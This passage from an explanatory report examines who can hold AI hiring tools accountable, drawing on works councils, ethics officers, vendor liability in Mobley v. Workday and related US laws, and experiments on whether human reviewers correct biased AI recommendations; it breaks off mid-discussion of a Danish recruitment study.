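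Hondrich and Mollen also give staff a legitimate reason, separate from fairness to applicants, to care about hiring software. When an employer automates hiring, knowledge about how to hire moves from its employees to the system and the few people who run it. This can weaken the employees' bargaining power.

### Who speaks for the applicants

The main objection to relying on workers' representatives is that a works council answers to current staff. Outside applicants can't vote in its elections, and they may be competing for a post with someone who can. The council may therefore favour current staff over outsiders, or spend its influence on matters that staff care about more, such as pay and shifts.

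German law gives a works council some means of protecting current employees, who have a real stake in the workplace. The council can require the employer to advertise vacancies internally, and it can refuse consent to a hire if there is good reason to fear that current employees will lose their jobs or suffer in other ways. But a council might also accept a scoring rule that rewards experience with the employer's own warehouse software, which would help internal candidates and exclude capable outsiders.

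The same law instructs works councils to promote equality between women and men in recruitment and to support the integration of disabled people, so their job is not only to represent current employees. But a rejected applicant has no practical way to make a council pursue these aims on her behalf.

The interests of staff and applicants also overlap. An employee who applies for promotion may go through the same parser, and a warehouse team suffers if the software rejects the best supervisors. When the council demands that the parser handle career breaks correctly, it helps both groups. The overlap is smallest when an employee and an outside applicant want the same job, and in that case the council is a poor advocate for the outside applicant.

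Employers can also ask job seekers directly. FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in algorithmic recruitment, included research with job seekers from minority backgrounds. Its partners from universities, industry and civil society turned the project's findings into three toolkits for different audiences. AlgorithmWatch's *Just Hiring! How to Reduce Discrimination when Using Algorithms in Recruitment* introduces these toolkits.

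Job seekers can compare their treatment by many employers, while a works council sees only one. They rarely know why a system rejected them, so their accounts are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving discrimination. Before each major change, the chain could pay a group of recent job seekers to try its application form and comment on its criteria. The group would have a stronger motive than the works council to protect outsiders, but no power to stop the system. The council could help by agreeing to withhold its consent until the chain had answered the group's objections.

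### What ethics staff do

Ethics staff are supposed to ask whether the chain should use a system, in addition to the compliance officer's check that it may lawfully do so. For example, an ethics officer could object to any scoring of career breaks before anyone knows whether a court would consider it discrimination.

AlgorithmWatch recommends that employers set up an ethics board to examine why they want to collect data about people. An internal board would include staff from HR, data protection and compliance, while an independent one would bring in outside stakeholders. It also recommends that employers find out whether a system disadvantages particular groups, let people correct errors and provide redress. These recommendations are mainly about employees, but an ethics officer could do the same work for applicants.

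The available research gives little reason to expect that ethics staff can stop a product by persuasion alone. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). Ethics workers struggled to get attention when their companies focused on launching products, and they found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics managers used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

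Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found a similar mismatch between the practitioners' work and their organisations' incentives. Companies often acted only after outside pressure.

Neither study counted how many products ethics staff delayed or changed, and problems fixed early may go unrecorded. The studies also concern people who build AI rather than employers who buy it. An HR department has no product to launch, so its ethics officer might face less pressure, although urgent vacancies can have much the same effect.

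A case outside hiring shows how much an advisory board's influence can depend on the company's goodwill. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 and kept facial recognition off its cameras. In 2022, it announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the board had opposed even a limited trial. Nine members resigned in protest and Axon paused the project, but resignation is a form of pressure that members can use only once.

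### Advice, vetoes and protection from dismissal

If the chain's ethics officer can only advise, the HR director may read her objection and buy the parser anyway. Advice is still useful when the director hadn't thought of the problem. The chain could make her advice harder to ignore by requiring the director to reply in writing and to send both the objection and the reply to the board.

A veto would let the ethics officer block the purchase herself. This would protect applicants better if she is right, but she may be too cautious, since people will blame her for a scandal but not for good candidates missed because she blocked a better system. Managers may also stop telling her about projects early, or appoint someone who never objects. A temporary veto would reduce these problems. For instance, she could suspend a system for two weeks, after which the board would have to decide and record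 its reasons.

The power to report lets an ethics officer take a concern past the HR director to the board or a regulator, so the manager who wants the system can't settle the matter alone. Reporting usually works more slowly than a veto, and some applicants may already have been harmed by the time the board or regulator acts. It also exposes the officer to retaliation, so the power is of little use without legal protection.

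EU law protects data protection officers, whose job is similar to an ethics officer's. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing their work, and they report directly to the highest level of management. Article 38 does not cover ethics officers unless they are also data protection officers.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects her if she reports a breach of the laws it covers, including data protection law, and has reasonable grounds to believe her report is true. If her employer then dismisses her, it must prove it had another reason. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act, but there will be fewer breaches to report until the Act's duties for hiring systems apply.

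The directive doesn't protect her if she objects to a practice that is lawful but unfair, and raising such objections is a large part of an ethics officer's job. The chain could fill some of this gap by giving her a contract that lets her address the board and requires the board's approval before anyone dismisses her.

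## The case for holding employers and vendors liable as organisations

The retail chain may buy the faulty parser even if an ethics officer with a well-protected job objects. Supporters of organisational liability think applicants the parser wrongly rejects should then have a claim against the chain, the vendor or both, whatever any member of staff knew or did. A company can usually pay compensation that would ruin a recruiter. It can also replace a product, hire more reviewers and require test results in its contracts.

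US law, like EU law, recognises discrimination without intent. In a disparate-impact claim, applicants have to show that a specific practice caused a significant disadvantage to a protected group, and the employer can then try to justify the practice. This makes the problem of many hands less serious, because a court doesn't need to know which engineer or HR manager made the mistake, although it still has to decide which company pays.

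### Employer, vendor or both

The employer is the usual candidate for liability because it opens the vacancy, chooses the software, sets the cut-off and benefits from the staff time saved, and the applicant already knows its name. In 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. Employer liability fits a case like this well because the employer itself allegedly chose the age limits.

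Holding the employer liable seems harsher when the fault is in a product that the employer can't inspect. A small shop that buys a standard package has little chance of discovering how its parser treats career breaks. But if ignorance were a complete excuse, employers would be better off not asking how the products they buy work.

The argument for vendor liability is that the vendor can often prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose a proper test of how the parser handles career breaks would cost its vendor $50,000, while each of its 500 customers could run a rougher one for $5,000. The customers would spend $2.5 million in total and still be unable to repair any fault they found, whereas the vendor could correct it for all of them at once. But the vendor doesn't choose the cut-off or know what a warehouse supervisor needs to be able to do. If it were also liable for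 its customers' choices, it might raise its prices or refuse to let them adjust the product.

Under joint liability, an applicant can claim against both the employer and the vendor. The strongest form, joint and several liability, lets her collect the whole award from either company and leaves them to divide the cost. This protects her if the vendor goes bankrupt or the two companies blame each other. It can also make a company that contributed little to the harm pay the whole award simply because it has the money.

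### Derek Mobley's allegations against Workday

The main American test of vendor liability is a lawsuit that Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, which sells HR software. Judge Rita Lin's July 2024 ruling, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), sets out his allegations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a degree in finance and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time.

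He was working at Hewlett Packard on a contract when he applied for a post there. He says its requirements matched the work he was already doing, but the company rejected him the next month. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m., which he takes as a sign that no person had read his application.

These are allegations, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

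### The July 2024 ruling on agents

Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor was neither. Lin agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself and hadn't shown that the company looked for candidates on employers' behalf. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

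But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged this, so his disparate-impact claims could continue. It made no difference to her that software did the work, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it.

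Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the definition to close this kind of gap.

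She also limited the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software isn't the employer's agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

### The age claim and the employer's own criteria

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim together with other applicants. Under the federal age discrimination law, people must opt in to a collective action, so they first need to know that the case exists. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which Lin issued that May, allowed Mobley to notify them. The standard at this stage is low, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the group once both sides had collected evidence.

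The group consists of people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform after 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin defined that phrase to cover cases where Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

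One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said the tool didn't recommend anyone or screen anyone out. Lin answered that an applicant labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final choice. She left open whether "good" or "fair" would count and told the two sides to try to agree on this.

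The group excludes anyone whom the software screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be in the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet. By this test, a filter for work permits at the retail chain would count as the employer's, and the ranking model's scores as the vendor's. The minimum-experience filter is harder to classify. The chain chose the number of years, but the applicant with the career break failed because the vendor's parser had lost five years of her experience. A court that looked only at who chose the criterion could miss the party that caused the error.

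Workday also objected that employers use its features differently and that the applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older people is a question common to the whole group. To get an order stopping the practice, applicants need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for money.

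Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period concerned. The group is much smaller than that, because many employers had not switched on the AI features and one person may have sent hundreds of applications. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

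### The 2026 rulings and the missing applicant data

In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts and the EEOC had accepted such claims for years. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

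Between those two rulings, the applicants had trouble getting evidence. To show that a tool disadvantages older people, they need to know who applied, how the tool rated them and what happened next. Workday stores this information, but it belongs to the employers. In May 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably use it to find people to notify, since its contracts allow disclosure under a court order. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the rules for gathering evidence require a company to produce only what it controls. The contracts' exception for court orders did not give Workday a right to demand the data from its customers whenever it wanted.

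Some of the employers had meanwhile told the applicants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work the problem out together. This seems similar to the problem Sharma and Molamohammadi describe, in which each company can point to another, but here it affects what the applicants can prove as well as who repairs the system. A law that makes both companies liable won't help applicants much if neither has to produce the records.

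Beeler also let Workday keep the results of its bias tests secret. She accepted that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were run to give legal advice, which made the results privileged. But Workday had to produce the reports it files with the government about its own workforce. It uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports could bear on what it knew about disparities.

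Lin's ruling of June 2026 strengthened the case for direct vendor liability under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if the employer was liable too. Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that medically examined job applicants. Under that decision, an agent is liable for its own part in regulated hiring work, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, applicants elsewhere can also use the state's law.

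The same ruling revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how software could detect those conditions. The new version alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* adds employment gaps to the list, so a court may eventually have to consider the kind of career break that the chain's software mishandled. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, and also rejected the theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

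### What Workday says in its defence

In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their main argument is that Workday gave all its customers the same basic screening technology, so a court can decide once, for everyone, whether that technology discriminates. A class action would generally cover everyone who fits the class definition, without each person having to join, as they must in the age case.

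Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group too. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, and that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to examine the relationship between Workday and the employer job by job.

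Workday also challenges the evidence, saying there is none that its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000 people in the age group. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. According to Workday, the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

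The comparison of employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail at any employer and people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have many to report. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off, and Beeler did not order Workday to produce that data. The point about scoring is stronger, because Workday's AI can't have caused a rejection if the recruiter read the application without any AI score.

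A spokesperson told ITPro that Workday's technology considers only job qualifications, that the company tests it rigorously for bias, and that customers keep "full control of their hiring process". The last claim connects the legal dispute to human oversight, because if a recruiter makes the final choice, Workday can argue that the employer alone should be held responsible. But if the recruiter mostly follows the software's ratings, the software has much more influence than this argument implies.

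Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, its members could still sue separately, but few people would pay for an expert to analyse a vendor's software over one lost job. Even if she lets the case proceed for everyone, the applicants will still have to prove that the tools discriminate.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and the right to see a report

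Plaintiffs can also sue a vendor without alleging bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores how well candidates match a job. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law, and a similar California statute. The federal act covers reports that a company compiles about people for employers, such as background checks, as well as credit reports.

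If a match score counts as such a report, the employer needs the applicant's written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can then dispute mistakes, and the company that compiled the report has to investigate. Kistler and Bhaumik say they had no such chance.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says it works with data that candidates have chosen to share or that its customers provide, and doesn't scrape social media. The legal question is whether a vendor like this compiles reports about applicants for others, or only supplies a tool that employers use to analyse their own files. The applicants' argument is stronger if the vendor adds information from outside the application.

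These rules would have helped the applicant with the career break more directly than discrimination law. She would have received the parsed record before her rejection, seen three years of experience where there should have been eight, and asked for a correction. She wouldn't have needed to know how the software treated thousands of other women. But the rules mainly protect people against inaccurate or undisclosed reports. If the parser recorded her career correctly and the ranking model marked her down for the break, she would learn what had happened from the report but might not have a remedy.

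### How American laws divide the duties

States and cities have assigned the duties differently, as the table shows. The Colorado row describes the law as the legislature passed it in 2024.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination law | Employers, employment agencies and, on Lin's reading, vendors that act as an employer's agent | Avoid discrimination in hiring | The EEOC and applicants |
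| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | The city |
| California's employment regulations on automated decisions | Employers and the agents who do hiring work for them | Avoid discrimination through automated systems and keep their data for four years | The state's Civil Rights Department and applicants |
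| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 version | Developers and the companies that use their systems | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; developers document their products, and users assess the effects and offer appeals | The state's attorney general |

New York's approach is simple for an applicant to understand, because the employer is always responsible for the audit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). A vendor that refuses to help with the audit faces no fine.

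California's regulations, in force since October 2025, define an agent by the work it does for an employer, including screening applicants, and specify that this work may be done through an automated system. They don't give vendors a separate set of duties. The definition resembles Lin's approach in *Mobley*. It probably covers a vendor that effectively chooses who advances, but may not cover one that only supplies neutral software.

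Colorado's law gave developers and employers separate duties from the start. Under the 2024 version, developers had to tell their customers about a system's known risks and how they had tested it, and employers had to use that information in their own assessments. Of the three state and city laws, this one matched responsibility most closely to what each company controls. Applicants couldn't sue under it, though, so its effect would have depended on the attorney general. The legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and reopened the law in its 2026 session, so employers should check the current text before relying on these duties or dates.

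Mills reports that, since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The retail chain couldn't escape a claim there by arguing that its vendor's model had made the decision. Federal law already stops employers from avoiding responsibility for discrimination by delegating it, so the Connecticut rule probably clarifies the law more than it changes it.

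### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped helping applicants with these claims. The EEOC supported Mobley early in his case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law, and the EEOC's guidance on applying the theory to hiring software has disappeared, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The loss is smaller than it might seem. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought a case of its own against an employer's use of AI, even before the order. (The iTutorGroup software applied a fixed age limit and didn't learn from data.)

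An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims, as HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* explains. The 2026 rulings in *Mobley* apply the theory despite the order. But the work of enforcement has shifted from federal agencies to private lawyers. A federal agency can investigate without waiting for applicants to discover a pattern. Private lawyers must find clients, obtain the data and pay the experts. They are more likely to do so if many people can share one case, so the decision on class certification now matters more.

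### Who bears the loss under an indemnity clause

If a court orders one company to pay an applicant, an indemnity clause may then move the cost to another company. In such a clause, one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses that the other suffers. The applicant can still collect from whichever company the court holds liable.

Suppose the retail chain opens warehouses in California, and a group of rejected women wins $3 million from it because the ranking model marked them down for career breaks. The chain pays the vendor $120,000 a year. Their contract requires the vendor to indemnify the chain for discrimination caused by the model, but limits the vendor's total liability to one year's fees.

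| Contract | Vendor pays | Chain pays |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| Indemnity limited to one year's fees | $120,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Indemnity limited to $2 million | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Full indemnity from a solvent vendor | $3,000,000 | $0 |

With the vendor's liability limited to one year's fees, the chain bears 96% of the loss, although its contract appears to make the vendor responsible. Even a full indemnity is worth no more than the vendor can pay, and a start-up that loses one such case may face claims from all its customers at once.

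The contract can also require the chain to indemnify the vendor for any claim connected with the chain's hiring. If a court then holds the vendor liable as an agent, the chain pays for a fault in the vendor's model. The vendor is legally liable but has little financial reason to improve its product. A small employer that has to accept standard terms may not be able to avoid such a clause.

Without a clause in the contract, the employer may be unable to share the cost. In 1981, the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, had no right to make a union pay part of the award, even though the union had shared in the discrimination. The same reasoning would make it hard for the chain to recover a Title VII award from its vendor unless their contract provides for it.

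Courts disagree about how far companies may pass on liability for discrimination. In 2010, a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer recover from its architect the cost of making apartments accessible to disabled people. It reasoned that a company that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. In 2017, another appeals court allowed Los Angeles to pursue a claim against a contractor over an inaccessible bus facility, because the contractor had allegedly broken its own promise to follow the accessibility rules. Neither case concerned hiring software, but they suggest that courts are more likely to enforce a contract clause that makes each company pay for its own failures.

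In the chain's case, the vendor would pay for faults in the model, and the chain would pay for faults in its own criteria and cut-off. The conditions for payment matter as much as the amounts. The vendor's update lowered the scores of people with career gaps, and the chain's staff skipped the test that should have followed it. A vendor could reasonably make its indemnity depend on that test, which would give the chain's managers a financial reason to allow the analyst time for it.

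### Whether liability improves oversight or paperwork

In theory, a company facing liability will spend money on oversight as long as this saves it more in expected claims. A rough estimate of those claims is:

expected cost = number of people harmed × chance that each one claims and wins × average award

The update made the chain send 21 wrongful rejections. Suppose an average award would be $50,000, but only one rejected person in 100 would discover the error, sue and win. The expected cost is 21 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $10,500. A supervisory team that works 16 hours a week at $50 an hour costs $41,600 a year. If the chain expects one such incident a year, avoiding individual lawsuits would save it less than the team costs.

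If one lawsuit could cover all 21 people and had a 20% chance of success, the expected cost would rise to $210,000, several times the cost of the team. The figures are invented, but the low chance of an individual claim is realistic. There have been few lawsuits over these tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* think one reason is that many applicants don't know employers use AI. Liability may therefore have little effect unless applicants are also told about the use of AI and can sue together.

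A company can also reduce its expected costs by making claims harder to prove. After Beeler's ruling on Workday's bias tests, Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, recommended that other companies have lawyers direct their tests to keep the results confidential. This is sensible legal advice, and a company may test more honestly if it knows opponents won't read the results. But if the chain's vendor treats its findings on career breaks as confidential legal advice, the chain's analyst may never see them.

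California's regulations create the opposite incentive. A court there can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the company did about the results. A company that wants credit for its tests will usually have to reveal them, which gives it a reason to produce tests that can withstand examination. A company with bad results may still prefer to keep them private and give up the defence.

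Research on older discrimination law gives reasons for both hope and doubt about holding organisations liable. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that many American employers responded to civil rights law with policies and complaint procedures that looked fair but changed little, and that judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance. An employer could use a human reviewer in the same way. If a court treats the reviewer's signature as proof of oversight, the employer has little reason to give the reviewer more than 72 seconds per CV.

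Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces over three decades in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity, through specialist staff or committees, saw the broadest increases in women and Black people in management. Training and performance reviews aimed at managers' bias did much less. In a related study the same year, Kalev and Dobbin found that government compliance reviews had stronger and longer-lasting effects than lawsuits, probably because the reviews changed how companies worked.

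Neither study was an experiment, and both concern managers' careers in the decades before AI hiring systems. They still give some reason to think that liability works better when someone inside the company has the job of acting on it and someone outside checks the result. For AI hiring systems, nobody has yet shown that employers or vendors facing greater liability make fewer wrongful rejections. A researcher could compare states with different rules, before and after those rules take effect, but would need the same applicant data that the people suing Workday have struggled to obtain.

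## Whether human reviewers correct the system's errors

Lawsuits and contracts can push an employer to check its software, but someone still has to review rejections and notice the wrong ones. Sceptics such as Green (2022) doubt that people do this reliably. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these documents demand, and that demanding it anyway helps organisations justify flawed tools.

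### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Some oversight policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that a person be able to overrule the software, or that the person's involvement be meaningful, for instance through training or an explanation of the score. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People tend to follow the software's advice even when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they are often wrong. He cites research on American courts which found that judges overruled risk scores in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants.

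His second criticism follows from this. If a reviewer catches few errors but the law treats her as a safeguard, an organisation can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend. At the retail chain, the HR director could assure the board that the faulty parser was safe because a recruiter checked the rejections. But the recruiter saw only the parser's record, and she would be blamed when the errors came out, much as Elish describes in her work on moral crumple zones.

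Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular prediction. His criticism therefore applies more to the recruiter who reviews individual files than to the analyst who monitors the totals. He writes about courts, police and welfare offices, but notes that much of his analysis also holds outside government.

Green wants institutions to do the work that policies now leave to individual reviewers, without removing people from these decisions or banning algorithms altogether. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the tool is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even if people review its output. The agency would also need evidence that its planned form of oversight works. Green suggests experiments with laypeople and then with the practitioners who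 would do the job. The public would review the explanation and the evidence before the agency could start using the tool, and the agency would afterwards monitor how its staff overrule the tool.

The retail chain could follow most of this procedure. Before buying the ranking model, the HR director would have to justify scoring career breaks. She would then give her recruiters files with known errors and count how many errors they caught. If they caught few, she could not present their review as a safeguard. Public approval is harder to copy because a private company has no electorate. A works council with the right to reject the model could represent staff, but outside applicants would still have no vote.

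Applying Green's standard fairly also requires a comparison with recruiters who work without software, because they discriminate too. In a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than the same CVs with Black-sounding names. An employer that rejects an imperfect tool returns the decision to people with similar biases. It needs to compare a recruiter using the software with the software alone and with a recruiter alone.

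### Noticing an error, overruling it and making outcomes fairer

A reviewer may notice that a score is wrong but not change it because she has a deadline. Another may overrule the system often, but mostly in cases where it was right. Studies of human oversight tend to measure only part of how reviewers detect and correct errors, which is one reason the studies seem to disagree.

The same number of overrides can make a system's results more or less fair. Among the retail chain's first 200 applicants, the system passed 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose the recruiter's log records ten overrides, all of them reversed rejections. If eight of those applicants are women, 42 men and 38 women go through and the ratio rises to 0.90. If eight are men, 48 men and 32 women go through and the ratio falls to 0.67.

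The ratio still doesn't show whether she reversed the right ten. A missing job can be confirmed by checking the original CV. Unfairness is harder to establish, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that without an agreed unbiased result, it is also hard to tell whether automation bias influenced the reviewer's decision.

### The University of Washington's CV experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much biased recommendations steer people who screen CVs. The researchers recruited 575 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and obtained usable data from 528. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

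Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. A separate panel had rated work histories for each job, and the researchers used the four with the most similar ratings. The researchers signalled race through names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student association. They included a fifth, plainly unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the experiment and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

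Participants first chose candidates without AI. In three further scenarios, they saw recommendations that the researchers had invented to simulate an AI system with no, moderate or severe racial bias. The moderate version matched the average preference of three real language models when they ranked similar CVs. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since there were four good candidates for three places, a participant who chose only good ones had to favour one group.

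The table gives the results for the eight well-paid jobs in the experiment.

| Recommendation | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No bias | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
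| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

The pattern was similar for the eight low-paid jobs. In both sets, participants departed significantly from the AI's preferences only when its bias was severe, and then by 9 to 15 percentage points. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said people accepted the biases unless they were obvious. This slightly overstates how much participants resisted obvious bias, since most of them followed the severe bias too.

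The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people notice errors. All four candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't lower the quality of the choice and gave participants an easy way to break a tie. Someone who saw two white men recommended in one scenario also had little reason to suspect a pattern. Still, a real shortlist has many near-ties around the cut-off, and a bias that looks harmless in each file could decide most of them.

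Even among participants who called the AI's recommendations poor, the chance of choosing mostly white candidates for a well-paid job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the AI if they noticed its bias. Noticing bias seems to help, but a reviewer who generally distrusts software may still miss the particular way it is wrong.

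The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 scenarios, or 15%, because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. They removed another 429 because of a mistake in the recommendations shown. Removing careless answers makes sense for measuring the AI's influence, but an employer would have to count them, because a reviewer who overlooks the CV entirely can't correct the AI's errors.

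### The European Commission's experiment with professionals

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for their study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The HR professionals chose whom to hire for a task, and the bankers chose whom to lend money to.

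The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

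Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade and its grade for each characteristic. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. HR professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen was good at sums, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

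Participants followed the two models equally often, and their review did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because participants overruled it and acted on their own preferences. Before choosing, 60% of them had said they preferred German applicants, and both Germans and Italians tended to favour their own nationality.

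In the Commission's own summaries of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both can be true, because overseers can ignore two systems equally often. An employer that measured only its reviewers' independence might have been pleased with these professionals, even though their independence did not make the outcomes fair.

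The participants in the American experiment followed the AI much more closely. One plausible reason is that they had no good basis for choosing among equal candidates, whereas the professionals in Europe compared applicants who differed and had just stated their own preferences. People may follow software unless they have a view of their own. If so, a reviewer adds her own biases to the system's in cases she feels strongly about and accepts its recommendations in the rest.

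Several features of the study limit what an employer can infer from it. The professionals saw six characteristics instead of a CV, and the job was adding up numbers. The researchers also found the generic hiring model more accurate than the fair one, at 91% against 85%, although they didn't use separate test data. Participants may therefore have done better by following the discriminatory model. A recruiter is in a similar position if her manager rewards results and doesn't ask how she got them. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

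### What happened when recruiters did this at work

The results of the Jobindex study in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* are more encouraging. The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each one, the software listed 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look at the list before searching the database herself, or skip the list. She then usually contacted 15 to 25 people about the job.

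The researchers used a version of the impact ratio that always divides women's selection rate by men's, so a value above 1 means women were selected at a higher rate. To judge the software alone, they looked at which candidates it would have contacted by following its ranking from the top.

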